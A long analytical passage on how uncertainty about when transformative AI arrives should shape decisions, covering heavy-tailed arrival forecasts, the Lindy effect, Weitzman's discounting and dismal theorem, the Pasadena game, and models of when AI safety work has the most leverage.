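Even when a belief can rank options, it may hardly be worth improving. Miles Brundage, who was then working on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that research on arrival dates had already provided most of its value by persuading people that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this foresight didn't help them prepare much. Someone still had to study the risks of each system as it appeared and persuade organisations to coordinate.

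Brundage's main point is that most actions worth taking are worth taking under any reasonable estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. His examples include assessing the risks of AI systems more rigorously, improving cooperation between developers, getting regulation started and bringing competent people into government. After about a decade in AI policy, he had seen few cases where more confidence about dates would have helped much.

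Brundage makes an exception for extremes, such as one year versus 100 years. But someone who thinks that AI could arrive next year or in 150 years assigns some probability to both extremes. Although Brundage gives her good reason not to care whether her median is 25 or 30 years away, she should care a great deal about how much probability she puts on the next few years.

Several people replied with decisions that do depend on when AI arrives. One pointed to interventions that could use up nearly all the money available, such as funding a frontier AI company. If the probability of AGI in the next ten years doubles, it is worth paying twice as much for something that only helps if AGI comes in that time. Arrival dates also affect the value of work on other problems. For someone whose median estimate is that AI will arrive in 20 years, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect loses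 more than half its value if AI would make it redundant. Brundage agreed that funding a preferred company could be a prominent counterexample, though he doubted that it depended on dates as much as it seemed to.

A technical researcher said he would choose different projects for different deadlines. With five years left, he would scale up the most promising existing methods despite their flaws. With ten, he would look for new concepts that others could scale up later, and with twenty he would spend more time mentoring people and clarifying the problems. He thought the relevant difference was proportional, so five years versus ten mattered a lot to him and 20 versus 25 much less. He guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers were in a similar position.

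Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argued more strongly in April 2025 against focusing on when AI will arrive. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth working on. Her campaign asks for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models, which she argues makes sense whether AI is coming quickly or slowly. She has also seen people abandon projects that might have had their greatest effect in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster project that turned out to be worse.

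That last mistake comes from treating a median as a deadline, so using the whole distribution properly would prevent it. The fragility argument is less convincing, because a plan whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives can still be much better than any plan that works equally well for every arrival date.

One reply to Elmore listed choices that depend on when people will make the key decisions about AI. They include whether to spend years at graduate school, when donors should spend their money, and whether to build a political strategy around the current US administration. The last of these is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a campaigner has contacts who will help only if AI arrives before January 2029. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution this has a 28% chance, so cultivating them has to be worth at least 3.6 times as much, when it works, as an approach that works under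 any government. Ord's distribution gives a chance of about 10%, and the figure rises to ten times. (This is a little harsh on the contacts, who could also influence decisions made before AI arrives.)

Whether to go to graduate school is a closer call. Based on his experience advising people about their careers, Lawsen (2023) thinks in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that AI timelines affect the value of a doctorate much less than personal fit does, since some people thrive on doctoral research and others find it miserable. A critic replied that if AI is coming sooner than people used to think, fewer of them should start doctorates. Suppose a five-year doctorate is useful only once it is finished. The woman with the table would need it to be about 1.15 times as valuable as something useful immediately, while someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative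 AI within five years would need it to be twice as valuable. The second person should demand a better fit, but an excellent fit could still be enough, so Lawsen and the critic can both be right.

Greenblatt has warned against fixating on the details of arrival dates, and thinks that a median of 15 years rather than six makes little difference to what people should do. But he says that if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%, people should perhaps change their strategy substantially.

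The threshold example helps explain why a large change in probability matters much more than a small one. Suppose that 1,000 people can each prepare for AI and gain 20, before costs, if it arrives within 20 years. Their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 20, so the probabilities at which they would start preparing are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If good evidence raises the probability from 20% to 25%, 50 people start preparing. They were nearly indifferent before, so their expected net gain is only 0.5 each on average, or 25 in total. If the probability rises from 20% to 50%, 300 people start preparing and their expected net gain is 3 each on average, or 900 in total, which is 36 times the benefit from a change six times as large.

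Brundage is probably right that refining a forecast by a few percentage points has little value for most people, and his critics are right that a big change in the forecast can be very valuable. But research can only help if it produces that change early enough for people to act on it. Greenblatt acknowledges that if a single algorithmic breakthrough could bring powerful AI very suddenly, it's possible that nobody would be confident it was close until it was basically too late. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has to prepare based on the wide distribution they already have.

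## Heavy tails and arrival dates with no finite average

The woman's average arrival date depended heavily on what she meant by "later, or never", and for some beliefs it has no finite value. Even a 1% chance of "never" makes the average infinite, since 1% of an infinite wait is infinite. The average can also be infinite for someone who is certain that AI will arrive eventually but doesn't know how likely it is to arrive in any given year.

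### An unknown hazard rate

Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and a forecaster thinks this chance is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Her hazard rate for the first year is the average of the two, 5.5%. The chance of twenty years passing without AI is 12% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower one. If that happens, she should put 87% on the lower rate (82 / (82 + 12)), and her hazard rate for the next year falls to about 2.2%.

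Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies this kind of learning. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. For example, a book in print for three hundred years will probably outlive one in print for three. The effect is often explained by survivors becoming tougher, but Ord shows that it also appears when the object doesn't change, provided that the observer doesn't know its chance of ending. In the woman's case, the effect applies to the period before transformative AI. Twenty uneventful years are evidence that transformative AI was hard to build all along, though they don't make it any harder.

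With only two possible rates, the effect soon fades. After a century she would be almost certain that the rate was 1%, and she would learn almost nothing from waiting longer. Her average wait at the start would also be finite, at 55 years (halfway between 10 and 100). Ord points out that the tail stays heavy only if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

A gamma distribution allows for this. It is a flexible curve over the positive numbers, with a shape *a* and a rate *b*, and a smaller *a* gives more weight to hazard rates near zero. A blog post that is also called *The Lindy Effect* sets out the model. If the hazard rate is *h*, the probability of no arrival by year *t* is e^(−ht). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives:

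P(no arrival by year t) = ∫ e^(−ht) × (b^a h^(a−1) e^(−bh) / Γ(a)) dh = (b / (b + t))^a

Γ(*a*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two exponentials combine into e^(−(*b*+*t*)*h*), so the integral becomes that of another gamma curve with *b* + *t* in place of *b*. It follows that after *t* years without AI, her belief about the hazard rate is a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b* + *t*, so her average hazard rate has fallen from *a*/*b* to *a*/(*b* + *t*).

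If *a* is 1 and *b* is 20, the probability of no arrival by year *t* is 20/(20 + *t*). The median is 20 years, and 12% of the probability lies beyond year 150. The 80% interval runs from a little over two years to 180 years, so "next year or in 150 years" would also be a fair summary of this belief.

The average wait is infinite because hazard rates near zero, though unlikely, imply enormous waits. If she counted every arrival after year 150 as if it happened in year 150, her average would be 43 years. With the cut-off at year 1,000 it would be 79 years, and at year one million it would be 216. Each time she makes the cut-off ten times later, the average rises by about 46 years, and it never levels off. She gives about a 1% chance to rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year, which adds 14 years to her average. Rates half as high are half as likely but mean waiting twice as long, so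 they add another 14 years, and each further halving of the rate adds about 14 more.

When *a* is above 1, the average wait is finite and equals *b*/(*a* − 1). All the beliefs below have a median of 20 years.

| Belief about the hazard rate | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival after year 150 | Average wait | Median further wait after 20 years without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, a = 0.5 | 24% | 21% | Infinite | 80 years |
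| Gamma, a = 1 | 20% | 12% | Infinite | 40 years |
| Gamma, a = 2 | 18% | 6% | 48 years | 28 years |
| Gamma, a = 5 | 17% | 2% | 34 years | 23 years |
| Known to be 3.5% a year | 16% | 0.6% | 29 years | 20 years |

Someone with *a* = 1 and someone with *a* = 2 would make nearly the same plans for the next five years, although the average wait is infinite for the first and 48 years for the second.

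Ord gets a similar result without the gamma distribution. He treats every hazard rate from zero up to some maximum as equally likely, and finds that the probability of still waiting eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, as it does when *a* is 1. He traces the idea to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white. After *n* white balls in a row, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next will be black. In the case with *b* = 20, the chance of AI in the coming year after *t* years without it is 1/(*t* + 21), which is what Laplace's rule gives if 19 years without AI are counted before the first of those *t* years.

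A constant hazard rate is a questionable assumption for AI because research effort has been growing. Ord also considers hazard rates that rise over time but whose overall scale is unknown. If the rate rises in proportion to time, the tail is still heavy, but the probability of still waiting eventually falls as 1/*t*² and the average wait is finite. If the rate rises exponentially, the heavy tail disappears. For example, if the true rate grows by 10% a year from an unknown starting point, a forecaster's hazard rate eventually settles at about 10% a year. The median further wait is then about seven years, however long the forecaster has already waited.

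A heavy tail is hard to justify for someone who thinks AI will arrive once enough computing power and research have gone into it, and that both will keep growing by a steady percentage. It makes more sense for someone who thinks AI needs an idea that people may not find for centuries, or that the growth will stall.

### Forecasts that keep receding

Suppose the woman adopts the belief with *a* = 1 and *b* = 20 in 2026. Her median arrival date is then 2046. If AI hasn't arrived by 2036, her median remaining wait is 30 years, so her median date is 2066. The date moves two years later for each year that passes without AI. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2046, her median remaining wait is 40 years, her median date is 2086, and her hazard rate is half what it was in 2026.

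She could have announced all of these dates in 2026, because each one follows from her original belief and the absence of AI. In 2026 she gave a 67% chance to arrival by 2066. She also gave a 50% chance to arrival by 2046, which would raise the 2066 probability to 100%. Otherwise it would fall to 33%. These two outcomes are equally likely and average to 67%, so she had no reason to expect her probability to rise or fall on average. Her forecast recedes only if AI hasn't arrived, and she keeps forecasting only in those cases. She would therefore look worse to anyone following her forecasts than the proverbial expert for whom a technology is always twenty years away.

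The expert who always says twenty years isn't necessarily inconsistent either. His forecast is correct for someone who knows that the hazard rate is exactly 3.5%, as in the last row of the table. But he lacks a good reason to be so sure of the rate.

A long enough wait without AI would favour the woman's forecast over the expert's. He gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in each successive period of twenty years, if it hasn't already arrived. Her chances for the first five periods are 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and 17%. A century without AI has a probability of 3% on his view and 17% on hers, so it would favour hers by more than five to one. The first twenty years without AI wouldn't favour either view, since both gave AI a 50% chance of arriving in that time.

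We can test whether a forecaster is learning without waiting a century, by asking her today what she will predict in 2036 if transformative AI hasn't arrived and nothing else has changed, and then comparing her answer with what she does predict. She should also respond to evidence other than the passing of time, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did when they moved their medians earlier because of AI's progress at writing software. A forecaster whose predicted date moves a year later every year, whatever happens in AI research, is probably not using the evidence.

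The Lindy effect can itself be a way of ignoring evidence. AI research is about seventy years old, so a crude version of the rule would predict another seventy years before it succeeds. Ord shows that if someone guessed, in every year of every person's life, that the person had as long left as they had already lived, half of the guesses would be too high and half too low. Yet under this rule, a five-year-old would be expected to live five more years and a ninety-year-old ninety more. The rule may give the best available estimate when age is the only evidence, but people know much more about AI than how long researchers have been working on it.

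### The same mathematics in discount rates

Economists use a discount rate to reduce the value of a benefit for each year that people must wait for it. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Martin Weitzman (1998) argues that when nobody knows which rate will be right in the distant future, one should average the discounted values rather than the rates.

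Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit of $100 in a century is worth about $37 today at 1% and 67 cents at 5%, for an average of $19. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same answer, while the average rate of 3% would give only $5. For a benefit in 400 years the equivalent single rate is 1.2%, and it keeps falling towards 1% as the benefit gets more distant, because the value at 5% becomes so small that nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%.

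Ord notes that the mathematics of an unknown discount rate is identical to that of an unknown hazard rate. In both cases the high rates matter less over time, because under a high discount rate the benefit would have lost nearly all its value, and under a high hazard rate AI would already have arrived. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied the idea to a survey of 2,160 economists. Even if each of them believed in a constant discount rate, the spread of their opinions would make the effective rate decline significantly over time.

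The decline depends on the rate being persistent as well as uncertain. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) tested this condition on two centuries of American interest rates. The hazard rate must also be persistent for it to decline. If each year's chance of AI were a fresh draw between 10% and 1%, the woman could learn nothing about future years from past ones, and her hazard rate would stay at 5.5% forever. She can learn from waiting only if what makes AI hard this year will also make it hard next year.

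Some economists reject Weitzman's rule, which Britain, France and Norway use to evaluate long-term policies. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argues that no social preference within the standard theory of discounted expected utility supports it in general. The rule averages discounted values, which is a disputable assumption about how to compare benefits at different times. Gollier's objection doesn't apply to arrival dates, because averaging the probabilities of no arrival is how one calculates a probability when the hazard rate is unknown.

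The heavy tail affects the value of long-term projects that transformative AI would make worthless. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 20, a benefit due in 40 years keeps a third of its value, because there is a one-in-three chance that AI won't have arrived by then. Assuming that the initial hazard rate of 5% lasts forever would leave only 14%. For a benefit due in 150 years, the figures are 12% and less than 0.1%, so ignoring the uncertainty about the rate would nearly rule out a project with such distant benefits.

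### Why the infinite average is usually harmless

Few decisions depend on the average arrival date. In the earlier example, preparing for AI costs 4 and returns 20 if AI arrives within 20 years. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 20, the chance of that is 50%, so preparing is worth +6. It would still be worth +6 if all of the later probability were moved to year 21 or to year one million, though the average date would change enormously.

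If an option's value always lies between −1,000 and 1,000, its expected value does too, however heavy the tail.

The tail can make expected values infinite when an option's value keeps growing for as long as AI doesn't arrive. Suppose the woman can start a job that produces 1 unit of good a year until AI arrives, or train for five years first and then produce 1.1 units a year. If she could work forever, both options would have infinite expected value, so she couldn't choose between them by comparing expected values. But if she will retire after 40 years, starting now is worth 22 units and training first is worth 19, so she should start now.

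The limit can change the ranking. If she were choosing for an institution that would last up to 1,000 years, starting now would be worth 79 units and training first 82. The two options tie at a limit of about 213 years. Her career will be far shorter than that, so she doesn't need to know exactly when she will retire, but the founder of a university might have to think harder about how long it will last.

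Whether the expectation is finite also depends on how quickly the value grows with the wait. When *a* is 1, the expectation is infinite if the value grows in proportion to the wait, but finite if it grows with the square root of the wait. With a higher *a*, the value can grow faster and still have a finite expectation. But if it grows by a fixed percentage every year without limit, its expectation is infinite however high *a* is.

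Another reason Ord distrusts infinite averages is that they depend entirely on waits far longer than any we have evidence about. A development that nobody has modelled could cut off the tail. Estimates of the median or the 90th percentile are much less sensitive to such possibilities.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A heavy tail in time is different from a heavy tail in stakes, where the probability of a loss falls slowly as the loss gets larger. Someone could be certain that AI will arrive in 2040 and still think the possible losses have no limit, or could have a forecast with an infinite average arrival date and think that AI will at worst put people out of work.

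Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how unlimited stakes can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. His example is global warming, but his list of comparable catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems". He compares consumption today with consumption in about two centuries. The poorer people are then, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. With a typical degree of risk aversion, halving their consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

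If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve with a known spread, the expected value of that extra unit would be finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and averaging over its possible values gives the curve much fatter tails, just as averaging over hazard rates fattened the tail of the arrival date. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the expected value is infinite for any finite amount of data. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee their descendants one more unit.

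Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption. This minimum depends on a number, here called *V*, that measures how much a society would pay to reduce its chance of destruction. If *V* is 100, the society would pay about 1% of its consumption to remove a 0.01% chance of destruction. The expected value of the extra unit is finite for any given *V*, but nobody knows what *V* is, and the dismal theorem states that the expected value rises without limit as *V* rises.

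His formulas show how much this matters. For a catastrophe of probability *p*, and with risk aversion at his suggested value of 2, the largest share of its consumption that a society would give up to avoid it is:

share = pV / (1 + pV)

Weitzman's example has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life and a *V* of 1,000, which gives a share of 83%. If *V* were 100, the share would be 33%. Someone who can't choose between those values knows that avoiding the catastrophe is worth a lot of effort, but knows little about how much.

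One reply is that no loss is infinitely bad, not even human extinction, as Summers and Zeckhauser argue in *Policymaking for Posterity* (2008). The economist William Nordhaus makes the point in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. He observes that on Weitzman's original assumptions they should pay this however small the chance of impact, even if it were one in 10 to the power of a million. But societies tolerate tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

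Another reply is to cut off the tail. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by at most about 12°C, which removes the infinity. Weitzman had already pointed out that a cut-off replaces the infinity with a finite number, but that this number may be very large and depend on where one puts the cut-off. His objection is strong against a cut-off chosen for convenience and weaker against one based on evidence. Still, even 12°C of warming could do damage that nobody knows how to measure.

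Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is as fat as the theorem requires. He starts from a less extreme assumption, that the probability of very low consumption falls as a power of consumption itself rather than of its logarithm. The expected loss is then infinite only if people are sufficiently averse to risk. To see how fat the tail is in practice, he looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that risk aversion would have to be about 4 or more for the expected loss to be infinite, which is higher than people normally show. But these were national disasters, mostly caused by wars and swings in commodity prices, while other countries could still trade and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a catastrophe that happens everywhere at once.

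His most useful objection for someone choosing between policies is that the theorem doesn't include a choice between them. If nothing can be done about the very worst asteroids, they are equally bad under every policy and so don't affect the choice. The expected loss could be infinite while the difference between two policies was finite and easy to calculate.

The theorem would affect a decision about AI only if the possible losses had no credible limit, their probability fell slowly enough as the losses grew, and the woman's options differed in how well they prevented the worst losses. Even then, she wouldn't need a better forecast of when AI will arrive. If arrival within 20 years carried an infinite expected loss that she could reduce, preparing would be worth any finite sacrifice, whether the probability of arrival in that period was 1% or 40%.

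Uncertainty about time can also create unlimited stakes. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, Weitzman considers a discount rate that has a tiny chance of being close to zero. Total expected climate damage then approaches infinity, because damage in the distant future may count almost as much as damage today. A hazard rate close to zero would have the same effect on a benefit that lasted until AI arrived, but the benefit could have infinite value only if it could last forever.

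### The Pasadena game

An infinite expected value at least has a direction. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek invented a game whose expected value is neither finite nor infinite. In the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, introduced, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes one toss she wins $2, if it takes two she loses $2, if it takes three she wins $2.67, and if it takes four she loses $4. The amounts go on growing and alternating between gains and losses. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives:

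1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

If she adds the terms in this order, the total approaches about 0.69. If she instead adds one gain, then two losses, and keeps repeating that pattern, it approaches about 0.35. She can get any total by changing the order, including plus or minus infinity. The game is the same in each case, so its expected value doesn't exist.

Nover and Hájek consider and reject three solutions: insisting on one correct order, allowing only finitely many outcomes, and limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Kenny Easwaran proposed another in 2008. The average winnings over many plays would very probably be close to 0.69, so he suggested using that as the value of a single play. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that in a modified version of the game, this kind of average may be a very poor guide to what one play is worth.

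*Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms of decision theory allow any finite value for the game. They even allow someone to prefer it to the Altadena game, which pays a dollar more in every outcome. That preference is plainly a mistake, so people can sometimes rank options that have no expected value by comparing them outcome by outcome. *Perplexing Expectations*, another of the pair's papers, suggests adding axioms to settle such cases.

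Arrival dates would cause this problem only if an option's possible gains and its possible losses each added up to infinity. Suppose that for every year before AI arrives, a charitable fund would do 1 unit of good if AI arrives in an odd-numbered century from now, and 1 unit of harm if it arrives in an even-numbered one. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 20, the contributions of successive centuries would alternate in sign and shrink about as slowly as those in the Pasadena game.

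It is hard to think of a real fund like this. Even if one existed, its trustees would get an answer once they accepted that its effects must eventually stop growing. They wouldn't need to know exactly when, because any sufficiently distant date would give nearly the same total.

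## Whether safety work does more good if AI arrives early or late

To add up an option's value over all the arrival dates, the woman with the table needs to know its value at each one. The value of going into AI safety depends on her *leverage*, which is how much good a unit of present work does if AI arrives at a given date. Suppose a year of her research would do five times as much good if AI arrived in 2030 as if it arrived in 2060. Then a 10% chance of arrival in 2030 should count as much in her plans as a 50% chance of arrival in 2060.

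Someone may focus on early arrival because she thinks it is likely, or because she thinks her work would matter far more if it happened, even though it is unlikely. Her reason affects which news should change her mind. A sudden improvement in what AI can do should mostly change her estimate of how likely early arrival is, whereas a government's decision to hire a thousand safety researchers should mostly change her estimate of how much her work would matter if AI did arrive early.

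### What changes with the date

One person's year of safety work would be a much larger share of the total if AI arrives in 2029 than if it arrives in 2060. Nearly everyone who will have worked on making AI safe by 2029 is already doing so or is about to start. Arrival in 2060 would allow three more decades of work, much of it by people who are now children.

She can also see more clearly what would help in 2029. Ord's 2014 essay on threats to humanity's survival, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing years ahead what work will help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may discover that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value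 of the same research done later. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in 2017, so nobody in 2014 could have aimed their work at it.

If AI arrives late, work done now has more time to bring in further work. Ord thought that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of labour later on. Not yet knowing what work will be needed is also less of a problem when building up recruits, money and political influence, because people can redirect these once they understand the problem better. He therefore advised people to spend the next decade mainly on growth, training and choosing a direction, and to leave most direct research until afterwards.

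His advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord's own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so the date has barely changed, but about half the time until then has passed. Recruiting someone who needs ten years to become useful made sense in 2014 but is risky now.

Ord saw a case for starting direct research early even when the deadline is distant, because some of it has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper. Hiring more people in the last few years can't make up for a late start on that work. He was less certain of this effect than of the others.

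Leverage also depends on how dangerous the arrival would be. A project that improves the odds of a good outcome by a tenth would lower a 50% risk of disaster by 2.4 percentage points. It would lower a 10% risk by only 0.8 points, because there is less to prevent, and a 99% risk by only 0.1 points, because so much else would have to go right. Early arrival is probably riskier, which usually raises leverage, but someone who thinks early arrival is nearly hopeless should conclude that it lowers leverage.

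### Why an extra year of work is worth less in a larger field

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) tried to quantify some of these effects. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now. He assumed logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same chance of solving it.

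The assumption suits problems whose difficulty is almost unknown. In a series of posts on how to prioritise research, Cotton-Barratt mentions building an economical fusion reactor and proving the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers. Suppose that making AI safe will take somewhere between one unit of work and a million, and that each factor of ten in this range is equally likely to contain the answer. There are six such factors, so each tenfold increase in total work adds a sixth to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 5%. If the total is *x* units:

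chance of success = ln(x) / ln(1,000,000)

gain from one more unit ≈ 1 / (13.8 × x)

An extra unit of safety work adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success when other people do 10 units, but only 0.007 points when they do 1,000. The effect of an extra unit is therefore inversely proportional to the total work people do by the deadline.

This would be a poor model if she knew roughly how hard the problem was. If she were certain it needed about 500 units, an extra unit would be useless in a future where everyone else did 10 but might be decisive in one where they did 499.

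### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt first assumed that present work has no effect on how much work other people do later. The value of a little extra work aimed at early arrival, compared with the same amount aimed at late arrival, is then:

value(early) / value(late) = P(early) / P(late) × relevance(early) / relevance(late) × total work(late) / total work(early)

Relevance here measures how useful work done now would be compared with work done just before AI arrives, so it accounts for nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt got estimates of each ratio from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked.

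| Ratio | Number of estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to probability of late arrival | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work if AI is early to its relevance if AI is late | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work by the deadline if AI is late to total work if AI is early | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work aimed at late arrival to past work aimed at early arrival | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

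Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3. Work aimed at early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. The main reason is that so few people would have time to do safety work before an early arrival.

His other model assumes that work breeds work. If the total grows exponentially until AI arrives, someone who makes it 1% larger today also makes it 1% larger at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whether the deadline is near or distant, so her leverage depends on the size of the field now. The smaller the field, the larger the percentage that one unit adds:

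value(early) / value(late) = P(early) / P(late) × past work(late) / past work(early)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought that both models were unrealistic, in different directions, and that the truth was probably between them.

Neither result is very secure. The eight people who estimated the ratio of probabilities had first discussed it together, and the other ratios are based on only five estimates each. Combining all the lowest estimates and then all the highest gives a range of 0.12 to 153 for the model without growth, and 0.17 to 17 for the model with growth. No one person may have held all the extreme views, but Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion.

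The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the gain from an extra unit fell with the square root of the total, ten times as much work would divide the value of her contribution by about 3.2 rather than 10. The model without growth would then give 1.04, which is almost a tie.

The total amount of future work is also uncertain, and Cotton-Barratt points out that estimates should average the gain from an extra unit of work rather than the total. Suppose AI arrives late, and people are equally likely to have done 10 or 1,000 units of work by then. The average total is 505, but the average value of an extra unit is the same as if the total were certain to be about 20. Work aimed at late arrival is therefore more valuable than it looks if there is a real chance that the field will collapse before then.

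Beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive have changed a lot since 2015, when Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought late arrival was much more likely. The woman with the table gives 39% to the next 20 years and 36% to the following 50, a ratio of about 1.1 instead of 0.22. If the other medians stayed the same, the model without growth would give about 16 and the model with growth about 3.3, so both would favour early arrival.

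But the other medians are probably out of date. In 2015 the estimates implied that people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival, but many safety researchers now concentrate on systems much like today's. If past work on early arrival now exceeds past work on late arrival by more than about 10%, work on late arrival again does more good in the model with growth, even with her probabilities.

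Cotton-Barratt's more modest conclusion, that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, seems most likely to hold up. An unusually good opportunity aimed at one period will often be better than an ordinary one aimed at the other. He also concluded that work aimed at late arrival is valuable mainly for the further work it attracts, and that people should choose such work with this in mind.

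### Dividing 50 units of work

The same assumption about returns can show how a whole community should divide its effort. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose AI will arrive early, in the middle or late, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Other people will do 10 units of relevant work if it arrives early, 100 if it arrives in the middle and 1,000 if it arrives late. A community has 50 units to spend now, and each unit helps with only one of these cases. If it spends *a*, *b* and *c* units on early, middle and late arrival, it should make this sum as large as possible:

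0.1 × ln(10 + a) + 0.3 × ln(100 + b) + 0.6 × ln(1,000 + c), where a + b + c = 50

The gain from adding one unit to a case is the probability of that case divided by the total work on it. Before the community allocates any units, the gain is 0.1/10 = 0.01 for early arrival, 0.3/100 = 0.003 for middle arrival and 0.6/1,000 = 0.0006 for late arrival. The first unit should therefore go to early arrival, even though it is the least likely case.

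Each unit spent on early arrival makes the next one less valuable. After about 23 units the gain has fallen to 0.003, and from then on the community should divide its effort so that early and middle arrival offer equal gains:

0.1 / (10 + a) = 0.3 / (100 + b), with a + b = 50

The solution is *a* = 30 and *b* = 20, where the gain from another unit is 0.0025 in both cases. This is about four times the gain from a unit spent on late arrival, so *c* is 0. The community should spend on late arrival, the case it considers most likely, only if its budget exceeds 557 units.

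| How the community spends 50 units (early, middle, late) | Benefit, with the best split as 100 |
|---|---|
| 30, 20, 0 | 100 |
| 50, 0, 0 | 93 |
| 0, 50, 0 | 63 |
| 5, 15, 30 (in proportion to probability) | 52 |
| 0, 0, 50 | 15 |

Dividing effort in proportion to probability loses almost half of the possible benefit. Putting all effort into early arrival loses very little, but only because the budget is small. If the community had 500 units, the best split would be about 142, 358 and 0, and putting everything into early arrival would achieve only 54% as much as that split.

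The best split depends more on what other people are doing than on the probabilities. If the chance of early arrival were 5% instead of 10%, with the difference added to late arrival, the community should still put about 13 units of work into early arrival. But if other people did 50 units of work on early arrival instead of 10, the community should put nothing into early arrival and all 50 of its own units into middle arrival.

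The illustration also assumes that work aimed at one date is useless at any other. Suppose instead that each unit aimed at early arrival did half as much good in the later cases as a unit aimed at those cases, while work aimed at the later cases did no good if AI arrived early. Then all 50 units should go to early arrival.

### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Cotton-Barratt treats preventing a disaster as equally valuable whenever it happens. In a January 2026 research note on leverage, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought drop this assumption. If AI would otherwise have taken over, the value of preventing it depends on how good the future would then be, and they think that this varies with the date:

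good done by preventing takeover = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of a future without takeover

They compare three dates by which companies might have fully automated AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably do it. Progress will then be very fast, and governments will have had little time to prepare. The safety community will be rich, but won't have time to spend most of its money usefully. By 2035, China might be in the lead, and businesses and governments will have had a decade to get used to systems at least as capable as today's. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and progress after automation will probably be slower.

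MacAskill and Taylor each estimated humanity's chances of clearing four hurdles after avoiding takeover, then multiplied their own four estimates together. Each estimate is conditional on humanity having cleared the earlier hurdles.

| Hurdle | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
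| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reason well about what to do and bargain successfully with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

(The note itself gives the totals for 2045 as 0.14 and 0.043, but the figures above them multiply to 0.16 and 0.042.)

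Taylor is about four or five times as optimistic as MacAskill, mostly because she thinks people with good enough values are much more likely to have power. This hardly affects how they compare dates, and both think the future is most valuable if automation comes in 2035. Taylor thinks it would be about 30% more valuable than if automation came in 2027, and MacAskill thinks a little over 50%.

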